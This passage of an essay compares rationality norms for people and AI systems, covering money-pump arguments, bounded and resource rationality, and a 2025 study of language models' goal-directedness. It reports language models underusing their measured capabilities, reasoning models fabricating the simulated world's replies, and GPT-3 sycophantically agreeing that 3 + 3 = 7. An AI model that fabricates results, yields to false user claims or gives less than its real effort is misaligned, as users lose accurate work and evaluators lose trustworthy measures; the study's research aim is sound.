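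The traveller loses $3 only if she acts on each preference as the trade comes up, keeps the same preferences throughout, and doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. When she holds C, she can see that if she trades it for B, she will then trade B for A, and end up with A and $2 less. She prefers C to A even without that loss, so she refuses. She makes only the first trade and ends up with the overnight flight for $1, which she prefers to what she had.

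Defenders of the axioms have tried to design sequences of offers that exploit even agents who know every offer in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of such arguments in 2022. But his arguments for transitivity make the important assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options.

The traveller also has to care about the loss. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer ended up back where she began, with less money, but she wanted to see Paris. Somebody who enjoys haggling might likewise think the trades were worth the $3.

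Even an agent that regrets the loss may not know what to change. The traveller thought each swap was an improvement, so it isn't obvious why her preference for keeping $3 should override the preferences that led her to spend it. Grace says it is unclear whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. In an example from the philosopher Adam Bales, an AI system with the same circular preferences designs its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to leave out one of those preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it will regard that as paying to make things worse.

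The simple pump also counts only against a circle of strict preferences, and the transitivity axiom rules out more than that. An agent can violate transitivity by treating A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, while preferring A to C. A dealer can exploit this agent only if the agent agrees to swap flights it considers equally good, and it has no particular reason to agree.

### Whether any behaviour is inconsistent

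Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's program produces action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the highest possible score at every step, so it is a perfect maximiser of expected utility. The traveller's choices can be explained in the same way. Perhaps she wanted the nonstop on Monday, the overnight flight on Tuesday, the one-stop on Wednesday and the nonstop again on Thursday, and was happy to pay for the changes. An observer who is allowed to describe her goals in this much detail will never find her inconsistent. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the same problem when goals are allowed to concern the agent's own actions.

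Shah concludes that a system that maximises some utility function does not necessarily pursue goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah's objection only partly undermines the case for a single standard. He argues against inferring goals from consistency, but defenders of a single standard make the reverse inference, that an agent with goals should be consistent. Shah accepts something close to this, since he thinks the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think. But his robot example shows that the standard rules nothing out until someone specifies what the goals are about. The traveller's three swaps were a mistake if she cares only about which flight she gets and how much money she has left, but they might not have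 been if she is allowed to care about the whole history of her trades.

Yudkowsky replies that training and evolution largely settle what agents care about. If engineers score a system on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will get low scores, and training will remove the preference for them. This is plausible for software trained to get its users cheap tickets, but it relies on how the system came to exist, which doesn't follow from the axioms. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* also expresses doubt that training would lead to one utility function for every context. A mind that likes both dogs and diamonds might learn not to waste either, yet still trade them off differently in different contexts.

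### Coherence as a pressure

Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely. She thinks the important test is whether an agent's behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

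Her software example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with no usable morning classes. Somebody could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the assistant's only goals are for its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

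Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent might notice the problem and reform itself, its designers might fix it or select a better system, or more coherent competitors might outperform it. She guesses that reform usually leaves an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before, with less internal conflict. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. The reformed agent also wastes less, so it should pursue its original goals more forcefully.

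This seems right for agents that have something like stable preferences and some means of correcting them. Richard Ngo replied that the main thing missing was not a better argument about probabilities. If maximising expected utility only describes behaviour, it fits every agent, so a push towards it is not yet a push towards having goals. Grace's appeal to internal preferences partly answers him, but she needs to say what those preferences are, and she admits that it is not always clear what inside a system would count as one.

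She also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate independence in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests the pressure can be weak. Engineers can change software much faster than evolution changes people, so the human record may be a poor guide to machines.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

Thornley denies that any of the theorems shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to expected utility but does not concern exploitation. The Dutch book results concern exploitation, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

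Completeness is the weak point. Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, one of which violates the axiom. This is easy to miss because an agent that has to choose always chooses something. Suppose the traveller has no preference between a dawn flight at $310 and a noon flight at $340. If she is indifferent, taking $1 off the dawn fare should make her prefer the dawn flight. If she still has no preference at $309, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

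A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The traveller holds the dawn ticket at $310 and swaps it for the noon ticket, since she prefers neither. The dealer then offers her the dawn ticket again at a total cost of $311. She has no preference between that and the noon ticket, so she may accept, and she will have paid $1 more for the ticket she started with.

She doesn't have to accept, though. Thornley suggests a rule that she never choose an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. She gave up the dawn ticket at $310, so she refuses it at $311 and keeps the noon ticket. The rule protects her from every pump of this kind. Thornley also proves that it never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them.

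John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested trading only for something strictly better. That rule blocks the $311 offer, but it also makes the traveller refuse the noon ticket and so miss the dawn ticket at $309 that would have been offered next.

Gustafsson has a stronger argument for completeness. It assumes that options an agent has already passed up don't affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley replies that this assumption is doubtful as a prediction about advanced AI, because an agent that takes its past refusals into account can avoid the loss. Some readers answered that an agent following his rule will look from the outside as if it ranked everything. One reply in the comments is that refusing the $311 ticket shows only that the traveller does not prefer it to the noon one, not that she values the two original tickets equally.

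Other readers rightly complained that Thornley's title overstates the case, since the theorems are real and do concern coherence. But the argument still fails, because a person or a machine can have goals without ranking every pair of options. Some researchers propose designing AI systems to leave some pairs unranked, for safety. Thornley's defence does not cover the circular preferences in the $3 pump, because his proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

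### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Bales thinks advanced AI would not have to satisfy expected utility theory to avoid exploitation. One reason is that nobody has a true money pump against agents that violate the theory's continuity axiom. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. This may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. An AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering might behave this way.

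He also doubts that complete immunity to money pumps is worth having. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies still use majority voting despite fierce competition, presumably because the risk is small or voting has other advantages.

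An inconsistency does harm only if the relevant trades come up. An exploiter has to know about the inconsistency, want to use it and have the right things to offer. Such a person could often cheat the agent more easily by lying to it, which would work even if the agent were perfectly consistent. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that designers could put into other work, such as teaching the system to understand financial markets. Exact consistency over a detailed picture of the world may require more computation than is possible.

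Bales's examples are good evidence that agents can succeed despite some incoherence, but weaker evidence about whether incoherence is a fault. A board could agree that circular votes are regrettable and still decide that preventing them is not worth the effort. Bales accepts that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet.

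### Who bears the loss

When the traveller makes a mistake, she loses her own money. If software makes three pointless swaps with her credit card, she loses $3 and the software may lose nothing it cares about. The argument still gives her and the software's makers a reason to fix the software, as Grace notes, but that reason comes from their goals rather than the software's. Two coherent agents can also waste money together. In one of Grace's examples, a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and then her AI system, which values red balls more on Tuesdays, buys her one for $15.

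Memory also matters. If the software starts afresh after every trade, it pays $1 in each session for a flight it prefers, and no session covers the whole cycle of trades. It is hard to call any one session inconsistent over time, but the user still loses money. The software also can't follow Thornley's rule without a record of what it has turned down. A person would probably notice after a round or two that she was back where she started.

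Copying a program can make the loss much larger. A dealer who finds circular preferences in one copy can run the same three trades on a thousand copies and collect $3,000. Bales suggests that access to an AI system's source code might make such weaknesses easier to exploit. But if nobody offers the trades, neither the software nor the traveller loses anything.

None of these differences depends on what the agent is made of. A traveller with amnesia is in much the same position as software that starts afresh, and a family that shares a bank account can lose money as the copies do. So defenders of a single standard can still say that if an agent cares about outcomes, and its losses add up across its choices, it has a reason to avoid strict preferences that would lead it in a circle and leave it worse off. This standard applies to humans and machines alike, but it is much weaker than requiring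 them to satisfy all four axioms. It also doesn't settle which preference the agent should give up, or whether giving one up is worth the trouble.

This reason can be much stronger in some cases than in others, as the reversal over the bag fee shows. Suppose a website lets customers change flights for $1 plus or minus the difference in fare. By switching between the two price displays, it could move the traveller from the one-stop to the nonstop and back, costing her $2 each time. If she books once and never changes her ticket, she has almost no reason of this kind to worry about the reversal, but a company whose software manages thousands of bookings on that website has a fairly strong one.

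## The case for one principle adjusted to each agent's resources

The effort needed to be perfectly consistent can outweigh the benefit. A traveller who compared every pair of two hundred fares to be sure she ranked them consistently would have to make 19,900 comparisons, and the best fare might sell out before she finished. Some researchers therefore judge every agent by how well it uses the time, memory and computing power it has.

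### From satisficing to the best program

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that a rational way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. He thought it was often rational to take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who can choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

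Satisficing doesn't specify how good is good enough, since someone who accepts the first gamble that pays a cent is also satisficing. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. But working out how long to think also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian found a way round this in 1995. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, assess the program that produces an agent's choices, not each choice or each stretch of deliberation. A program is bounded-optimal if it is the best in this sense:

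best program = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and E is the environment, or a range of environments weighted by their probabilities. V is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in that environment, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. The program has to be the best one, but it doesn't have to work that out while it is running.

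In chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. No program can play perfectly under tournament rules on an ordinary computer. But a computer can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected score against a given group of opponents. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable, even if nobody knows which program achieves it.

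Russell and Subramanian identified the best program for some simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. If the deadline is known, the sorter should use the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, it should use the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

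An unpredictable deadline can change which procedure a machine should use. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slowest procedure has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so using it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 0.5 probability of finishing in time, so using it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same machine should therefore use the slowest procedure if it knows it has ten seconds, but not if the deadline could fall at any moment within them.

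Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths adapted this idea to human minds. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, and credits Russell and Subramanian for the underlying framework. For a single decision, the best strategy in slightly simplified form is

best strategy = argmax over h in H of ( E[utility of the result] − E[cost of using h] )

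where H is the set of strategies that the person's brain can carry out. The cost includes whatever else she could have done with the same time and attention. This resembles the economist George Stigler's 1961 account of shoppers who weigh the time it takes to collect prices against the money it saves, but Lieder and Griffiths also count the effort of thinking about the prices. They don't suppose that people solve this equation. They think evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, although not perfect ones, because learning has limits too.

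### One principle, two verdicts

Suppose that a shopper who checks n fares on some route can expect to pay 10/n dollars more than the lowest fare, and that each check costs c dollars. The total expected loss is

loss(n) = 10/n + c × n

The first term falls as the shopper checks more fares and the second rises. The loss is smallest where its slope, −10/n² + c, is zero, so the best number of checks is

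n = √(10/c)

If a traveller values her time at $30 an hour and needs 48 seconds to read a fare, each check costs her $0.40. She should check √25 = 5 fares, with an expected loss of $4, half in overpayment and half in time. If she checked a hundred fares, she would save another $1.90 on the ticket but spend $38 more of her time. A program that can check a fare for a tenth of a cent should check √10,000 = 100 fares, with an expected loss of 20 cents. If it stopped after five, as the traveller should, it would lose about $2, ten times as much.

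The right number of checks depends on what each check costs, not on whether a human or a program does the checking. If the traveller has to wait while the program spends 48 seconds on each fare, each check costs her 40 cents again, and the program should stop after five. If she checks fares herself at a bus stop with little else to do, the cost might fall to 10 cents, and she should check ten. Two people can also need different strategies. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a memory technique designed for somebody who can keep seven items in mind might be disastrous for somebody who can keep only four.

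The same reasoning supports a more lenient judgment of the traveller who reverses her choice when the website lists the bag fee separately. Suppose a nonstop flight is worth $32 more to her than a one-stop. At $340 for the nonstop and $310 for the one-stop, the two are almost equally good for her, and choosing the wrong one costs her $2, the same as four minutes of thought. If the nonstop is worth $100 more to her, choosing the one-stop costs her $70, and she should have taken a moment to think. The two cases are equivalent under transitivity and the other axioms.

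### Which limits people and machines share

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape human minds. People have limited time, since they have to learn everything in less than a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain with a fixed capacity. And they have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. The limits make one another worse, since someone short of time can't add a second brain or transfer a half-finished calculation directly into a colleague's brain.

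Griffiths uses these limits to explain some features of human thought. People learn from few examples because anyone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would probably have been killed before learning to. They use language and teaching because they can't pass knowledge directly from one brain to another. They break problems into subgoals because they can't plan the whole solution in advance.

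The Rubik's cube illustrates this last point. It can be solved from any position in at most twenty moves, but the shortest solutions have so little structure that storing them takes a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around fifty moves. Their methods use subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and fit in a short booklet. A person who takes fifty moves may therefore be doing as well as her memory allows, while a computer that has the table and takes fifty moves is doing badly.

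Machines can escape all three limits. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also add processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another. Griffiths expects machines without these limits to lack some traits people associate with intelligence, but he doesn't think that makes them less intelligent.

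AI systems don't always escape human limits, however. Software that books flights may have learned from far more text than its user could ever read, but it has to learn what she likes from a few messages, and she may give up on it if it learns slowly. Every fare it checks uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. A thousand copies can share what they learned in training, but none of them can read the user's wishes directly from her mind, so they depend on language much as a human travel agent does. Griffiths thinks few machines face all three human limits at once, but that a space probe might, because it has to act on its own with little power and a slow link to Earth. What the principle requires therefore depends on the particular AI system and what it has to do.

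### Whether language models use the abilities they have

To apply a standard of this kind, researchers have to separate what an agent can't do from what it merely doesn't do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried this with language models. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The formula, with simplified symbols, is

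GD = ( E[R_actual] − E[R_random] ) / ( E[R_full] − E[R_random] )

R is the reward, such as the height of a tower the model builds. R_actual is what the model achieves, R_random is what it would achieve by acting at random, and R_full is what it would achieve by making full use of its relevant capabilities. Suppose random choices produce towers that average 15 cm, full use of the model's capabilities would produce an average of 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its capabilities.

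The models worked in a simulated world that they could act on only through text. It contained three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
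- In Cognitive Effort, the model knew the heights and had to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one was as high as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the simulated world had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

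Everitt and colleagues then tested each part of these tasks separately. They asked the models to estimate the height of one block, list possible arrangements, calculate how high the towers in an arrangement would be, pick the best arrangement, and build an arrangement that the researchers had chosen.

They used the results to simulate how the model would perform if it fully used its capabilities. For Information Gathering, the simulation added an error to each block's true height, drawn from the errors the model had made when asked only to estimate heights. It then picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights and recorded their true heights. It repeated this 10,000 times. For the other tasks, it also used the number of arrangements the model could generate and its typical errors in comparing, choosing and building them.

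The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on each task with each number of blocks, and left out runs that the model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the simulated world's replies, so the researchers could not test them systematically. Later models may well behave differently.

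Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall a little short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a full score. Several models got full marks on Cognitive Effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when they had nothing else to do, but were no better than the others at Plan and Execute, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

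The main problem was that every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its whole task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. It built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

Everitt and colleagues tested some other explanations. Models sometimes get worse as a conversation grows longer, so the researchers took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, which suggests that length was not the main cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could have done. The models ranked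 in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down.

This is fairly good evidence that the models did worse than they could have, but using a capability fully isn't always the best way to use it. The score depends only on the towers, with no deduction for measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measuring. The benefit of further measurements also shrinks quickly. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, the average of four readings by 0.45 cm, and the average of sixteen by about 0.23 cm. If measuring has some downside for the model, there is a best number of measurements to take, just as there is for fares.

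Skipping some measurements was plainly sensible. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two tallest three more times each and built the tallest possible tower. Measuring the short blocks again would have been a waste. But most models didn't arrange the blocks as well as they could have, so sensible choices can't explain all the missing measurements. A user who wants the tallest tower has reason to complain, even if training gave the model some other goal that it pursued well. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows this complaint, because its utility function defines the designer's problem and need not exist inside the agent.

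People also measure more carefully when measuring is their only job. Psychologists have tests for how long people persist. Some tests require more and more work for each further reward of the same size, and others ask participants to make words from sets of letters, some of which can't form a word. To compare people with models on Everitt and colleagues' scale, researchers would need to test each person on the separate parts of the task and then on the whole. They could then compare how fully a person and a model use their abilities, even if one is much better with blocks.

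### Whether every behaviour would count as optimal

Critics worry that the principle can excuse anything. In the fare example, a shopper who stops after n checks behaves optimally if each check costs her 10/n² dollars. If she stops after one, a defender can say she finds checking so tedious that each check costs her $10. If she stops after twenty, the defender can put the cost at two and a half cents. Bounded optimality has a similar problem, because if a machine can run only one program, that program is the best it can run. Rohin Shah objected to the coherence arguments that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Here the critic can keep the utility function fixed and get the same result by changing the limits.

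Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise this problem in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They complain that a theorist is free to appeal to limits on time in one experiment, memory in the next and attention in a third, and can end up with a "just-so" story for each. They would rather use a single limit everywhere, on how much information a mind can store or transmit.

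Lieder and Griffiths reply that the limits are real properties of the brain, and that researchers should measure them independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Researchers could time the traveller as she reads a few fares and find out what she earns in an hour. If each check takes 40 cents' worth of her time and she regularly stops after one fare, she is stopping too early, however tedious she finds it. If she would really pay $10 to avoid reading another fare, she should be willing to pay nearly that much for someone else to read it, and researchers could test that too. When researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, Lieder and Griffiths want them to test the resulting model on behaviour it was not designed to fit.

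Researchers can also change the task. Children under about eight are often poor at combining what they see with what they have learned to expect. In another commentary, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that six- and seven-year-olds did this as well as adults when the task was simpler. Together, these results are better evidence of a limit on how much children can handle at once than failure at the harder task alone.

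People can also fall short of this standard. In some experiments, participants judge whether more dots are moving left or right and try to earn points as quickly as possible. Researchers can calculate how much evidence participants should gather before answering. Participants gathered more than this, although psychologists have often complained that people decide too quickly and with too little thought.

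These replies answer the objection in principle, but applying them is harder. Lieder and Griffiths admit that measuring mental limits is difficult and often requires further assumptions, so their models can be hard to refute. Many strategies may also do almost equally well. The traveller who should check five fares loses $4.10 if she checks four and about $4.07 if she checks six. A few cents would give her little reason to learn the exact optimum, and an observer could learn little if she missed it.

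Limits are often easier to measure in software than in people, because engineers can time a program, restrict its memory and run it again from the same starting point. Everitt and colleagues measured the models' abilities independently, and most of the models did worse than their measured abilities allowed. But the method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model is also careless when it has only one block to measure, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. Psychologists face the same difficulty, because a memory test shows a person's limits only if she is trying.

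### Which limits excuse an agent

Even if researchers can measure a limit, it may not excuse the agent. Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as fixed and judge the program, but it isn't obvious which parts of a language model belong to each. If the machine is the computer chips and the program is the trained network, then a model that measures too little is a poor program, because the same chips could run a better one. If the trained network is part of the machine and only the instructions count as the program, the model may be doing nearly as well as it can. Even then, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with a few words of encouragement, so its usual instructions were not the best. The same question arises about people, since a traveller's impatience might be a fixed feature of her brain or a habit she could lose. Lieder and Griffiths treat people's limits as fixed when working out the best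 strategy, but accept that some limits change with age and tiredness.

In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, the philosopher Matteo Colombo doubts that resource rationality is a requirement of rationality. He says it isn't obvious that arguments for expected utility, such as Dutch book arguments, also support it, and he asks how close to the best strategy an agent must come to count as rational. Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely clear about what they are claiming. They say they did not design resource rationality as a new standard for judging people, but elsewhere they call it a more realistic normative standard than logic or expected utility theory.

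Colombo's first doubt has a fairly simple answer. An agent has a reason to switch strategies if another would get it more of what it wants, after accounting for every downside it cares about. This is close to the reason for avoiding a money pump, and it doesn't depend on any of the axioms. His question about how close is close enough is harder to answer. One could treat rationality as a matter of degree and report how much the agent loses, which for a traveller is $4 if she checks five fares and $40.10 if she checks a hundred.

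Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, ask whether computational limits should affect what counts as rational. They point out that in medicine and law, people want the best possible decision, not just an adequate one. Suppose a tired juror weighs the evidence as well as he can and convicts an innocent man. He may not deserve much blame, but he has still reached the wrong verdict, and the court would have done better to let him rest first. Similarly, if a small language model books a bad flight when a larger one would have found a good one, its limits may excuse the model but not the company that chose it.

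Christopher Cherniak's 1986 idea of minimal rationality, as Russell and Subramanian describe it, sets a lower bound, rather than an upper one, on the reasoning powers of any rational agent. This would avoid some odd results of bounded optimality. A thermostat may well control a room's temperature as well as any program could on such simple hardware. If so, it is bounded-optimal, but few people would call it a model of rationality. Under a lower bound, the thermostat would have too little reasoning power to qualify, however well it used its hardware.

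Somebody then has to set the bound. If it is the same for every agent, part of the standard no longer adjusts to resources. If an agent with a $300 budget books a $270 flight with a $40 bag fee because it can't add the two numbers, it might be doing the best it can and still fall below the bound.

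## The case for different norms for humans and AI systems

Some philosophers and scientists think the norms for people either don't apply to AI systems such as flight-booking software or apply in another form. In their view, this software is more like a thermostat than a person, even if it can hold a conversation. If a traveller books a flight for the wrong day, a friend may tell her she was careless, and she may agree, whereas the owner of a thermostat that lets a room go cold repairs or replaces it.

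Defenders of different norms for people and AI systems need a difference between the two that goes beyond what each wants, knows and can compute, because a common standard can already allow for those. The three main candidates are that people can choose their own goals, that people can recognise a norm and try to follow it, and that a person is one agent who continues through time, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and give each a different role.

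### Whose goals they are

A traveller looking for the cheapest flight to Cancún may realise that she wants a rest and not a beach, and go to stay with her sister instead. If rationality covers ends as well as means, she could find the cheapest flight without a mistake and still be irrational to take it, whereas software that found the same flight would have done everything she asked.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) regard this limited role as a defect. They start from Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model, in which a machine learns to achieve a fixed objective that engineers give it. People rarely state their objectives precisely enough for this to be safe. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell would have machines try to find out what people want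 and remain uncertain about it, so that they have a reason to ask. Wright and Sparks think he should have gone further, because people sometimes want pointless or harmful things, and a machine that skilfully delivers them isn't, in their view, really intelligent. They want machines to respond to reasons for adopting one end over another.

This complaint is about machines as engineers build them now, and it supports holding people and machines to the same standard, one fuller than instrumental rationality. Wright and Sparks do not ask for autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, however, because machines may never have the freedom it requires. Their proposal also assumes a value-based theory of ends. On a desire-based theory, software could still help a traveller reconsider her holiday by asking her a few questions, but it would be learning about her desires and not its own.

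In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot have goals of its own. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats, assembles them into working parts, and maintains the conditions for this by controlling what passes through its membrane. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to go on existing. Even a bacterium has to act to reach that goal, for example by swimming towards food, though Jaeger doesn't think this takes thought or intention. A program, by contrast, depends on people for its instructions, its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. Jaeger accepts that a program may select among tasks, and that modern training often sets the task very indirectly, but he holds that the goals still come from outside, as even a language model's task of completing text does.

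He adds that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems lack a clear definition, while algorithms exist in a "small world", where everything is already well defined. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later paper he co-wrote, argues that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism picks out what is relevant to it. A traveller who wants "a proper break" has to work out what would count as one, and ranking a fixed list of fares consistently won't help her do that. But she can also type the phrase into a language model, and may get back questions about what she enjoys and a suggestion of a week in the mountains. Jaeger would call this mimicry, but the traveller can still judge whether the suggestion suits her.

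Wright and Sparks draw the line at reasoning about ends, which neither a bacterium nor a thermostat can do, while Jaeger draws it at self-maintenance, which bacteria share with people. If a bacterium swims towards a poison that resembles sugar, few people would call it irrational, although the goal it fails to reach is its own. So having its own goals isn't enough to make an agent subject to norms of rationality. It doesn't seem necessary either. If a human travel agent books a client's flight for the wrong month, he has chosen bad means to somebody else's end. Jaeger could reply that the travel agent took on the client's goal to earn a living, which is a goal of his own. That may explain why he books flights for clients, but it doesn't explain why this booking is wrong.

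In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025, updated 2026) treat having goals set from outside as a feature of present AI systems. For now, a passenger chooses the destination and a driverless car works out the steps. Agents in nature also revise their final goals, because fixed responses, though they take less thought, leave an agent unable to adapt when circumstances change. For the same reason, engineers might build AI systems that revise their goals. Jaeger would presumably deny that these goals were the systems' own, since people would have supplied the procedure for revising them. But human goals also come partly from things people don't choose, such as hunger and upbringing.

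A critic can still question whether the traveller should go to Cancún at all, but can usually judge present software only on how well it got her there. This difference in scope also exists between a client and a human travel agent, so it depends on who chooses the goal rather than on who is human.

### Making a mistake and malfunctioning

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) argues that good behaviour in tests cannot show that an AI system is "responsible" or "ethical". He thinks an agent must act intentionally, answer for its actions, understand and respect the norms that govern its behaviour, and bear the consequences to have such properties. He says human agents meet these conditions and current AI systems do not. He also distinguishes prediction from deliberation. A model of the world can indicate what might happen, but deciding what to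 do about it requires weighing competing goals and values, which he thinks people do effortlessly.

Much of Sifakis's article describes how engineers might design agents that plan and choose among goals, and he doesn't claim that machines could never deliberate. Some of his conditions seem to concern responsibility more than rationality. A man who won't live to see the consequences of his choice can still choose badly. And if a norm applied only to agents who understood it, most people who violate the independence axiom would be exempt, because they have never heard of it.

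*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) explains a related definition by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who counts behaviour as rational for a person if she wouldn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. If the traveller sees that $310 and "$270 plus $40" are the same price, and wishes she had chosen consistently, her reversal was irrational. If she can't follow the arithmetic, she can't be blamed for the reversal. A thermostat can't consider any analysis, so it is never irrational in this sense. The definition is hard to apply to language models because some will accept almost any criticism. GPT-3, for example, would say that 3 + 3 = 6, then apologise and agree if the user insisted that the answer was 7.

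The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes following a norm from merely conforming to it. For example, a driver whose car can't exceed the speed limit conforms to the limit whether or not she cares about it. An agent committed to a norm may sometimes break it, but accepts criticism and tries to do better, and others may hold it responsible for its mistake. If a system with no such commitment breaks the norm, Fleig-Goldstein calls it incompetent and considers blame inappropriate.

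He thinks researchers are a long way from being able to identify a model's beliefs and desires from its internal activity, so he proposes testing its behaviour. Researchers pick a goal, change one of the system's limits, and see whether the system adjusts its method to do as well as its new limits allow. He calls the ability to do this a meta-reflective capacity. For example, a shopper with this capacity checks more fares when each check takes less effort. A program that always checks five fares lacks it, and does well only when five happens to be a suitable number for the effort involved.

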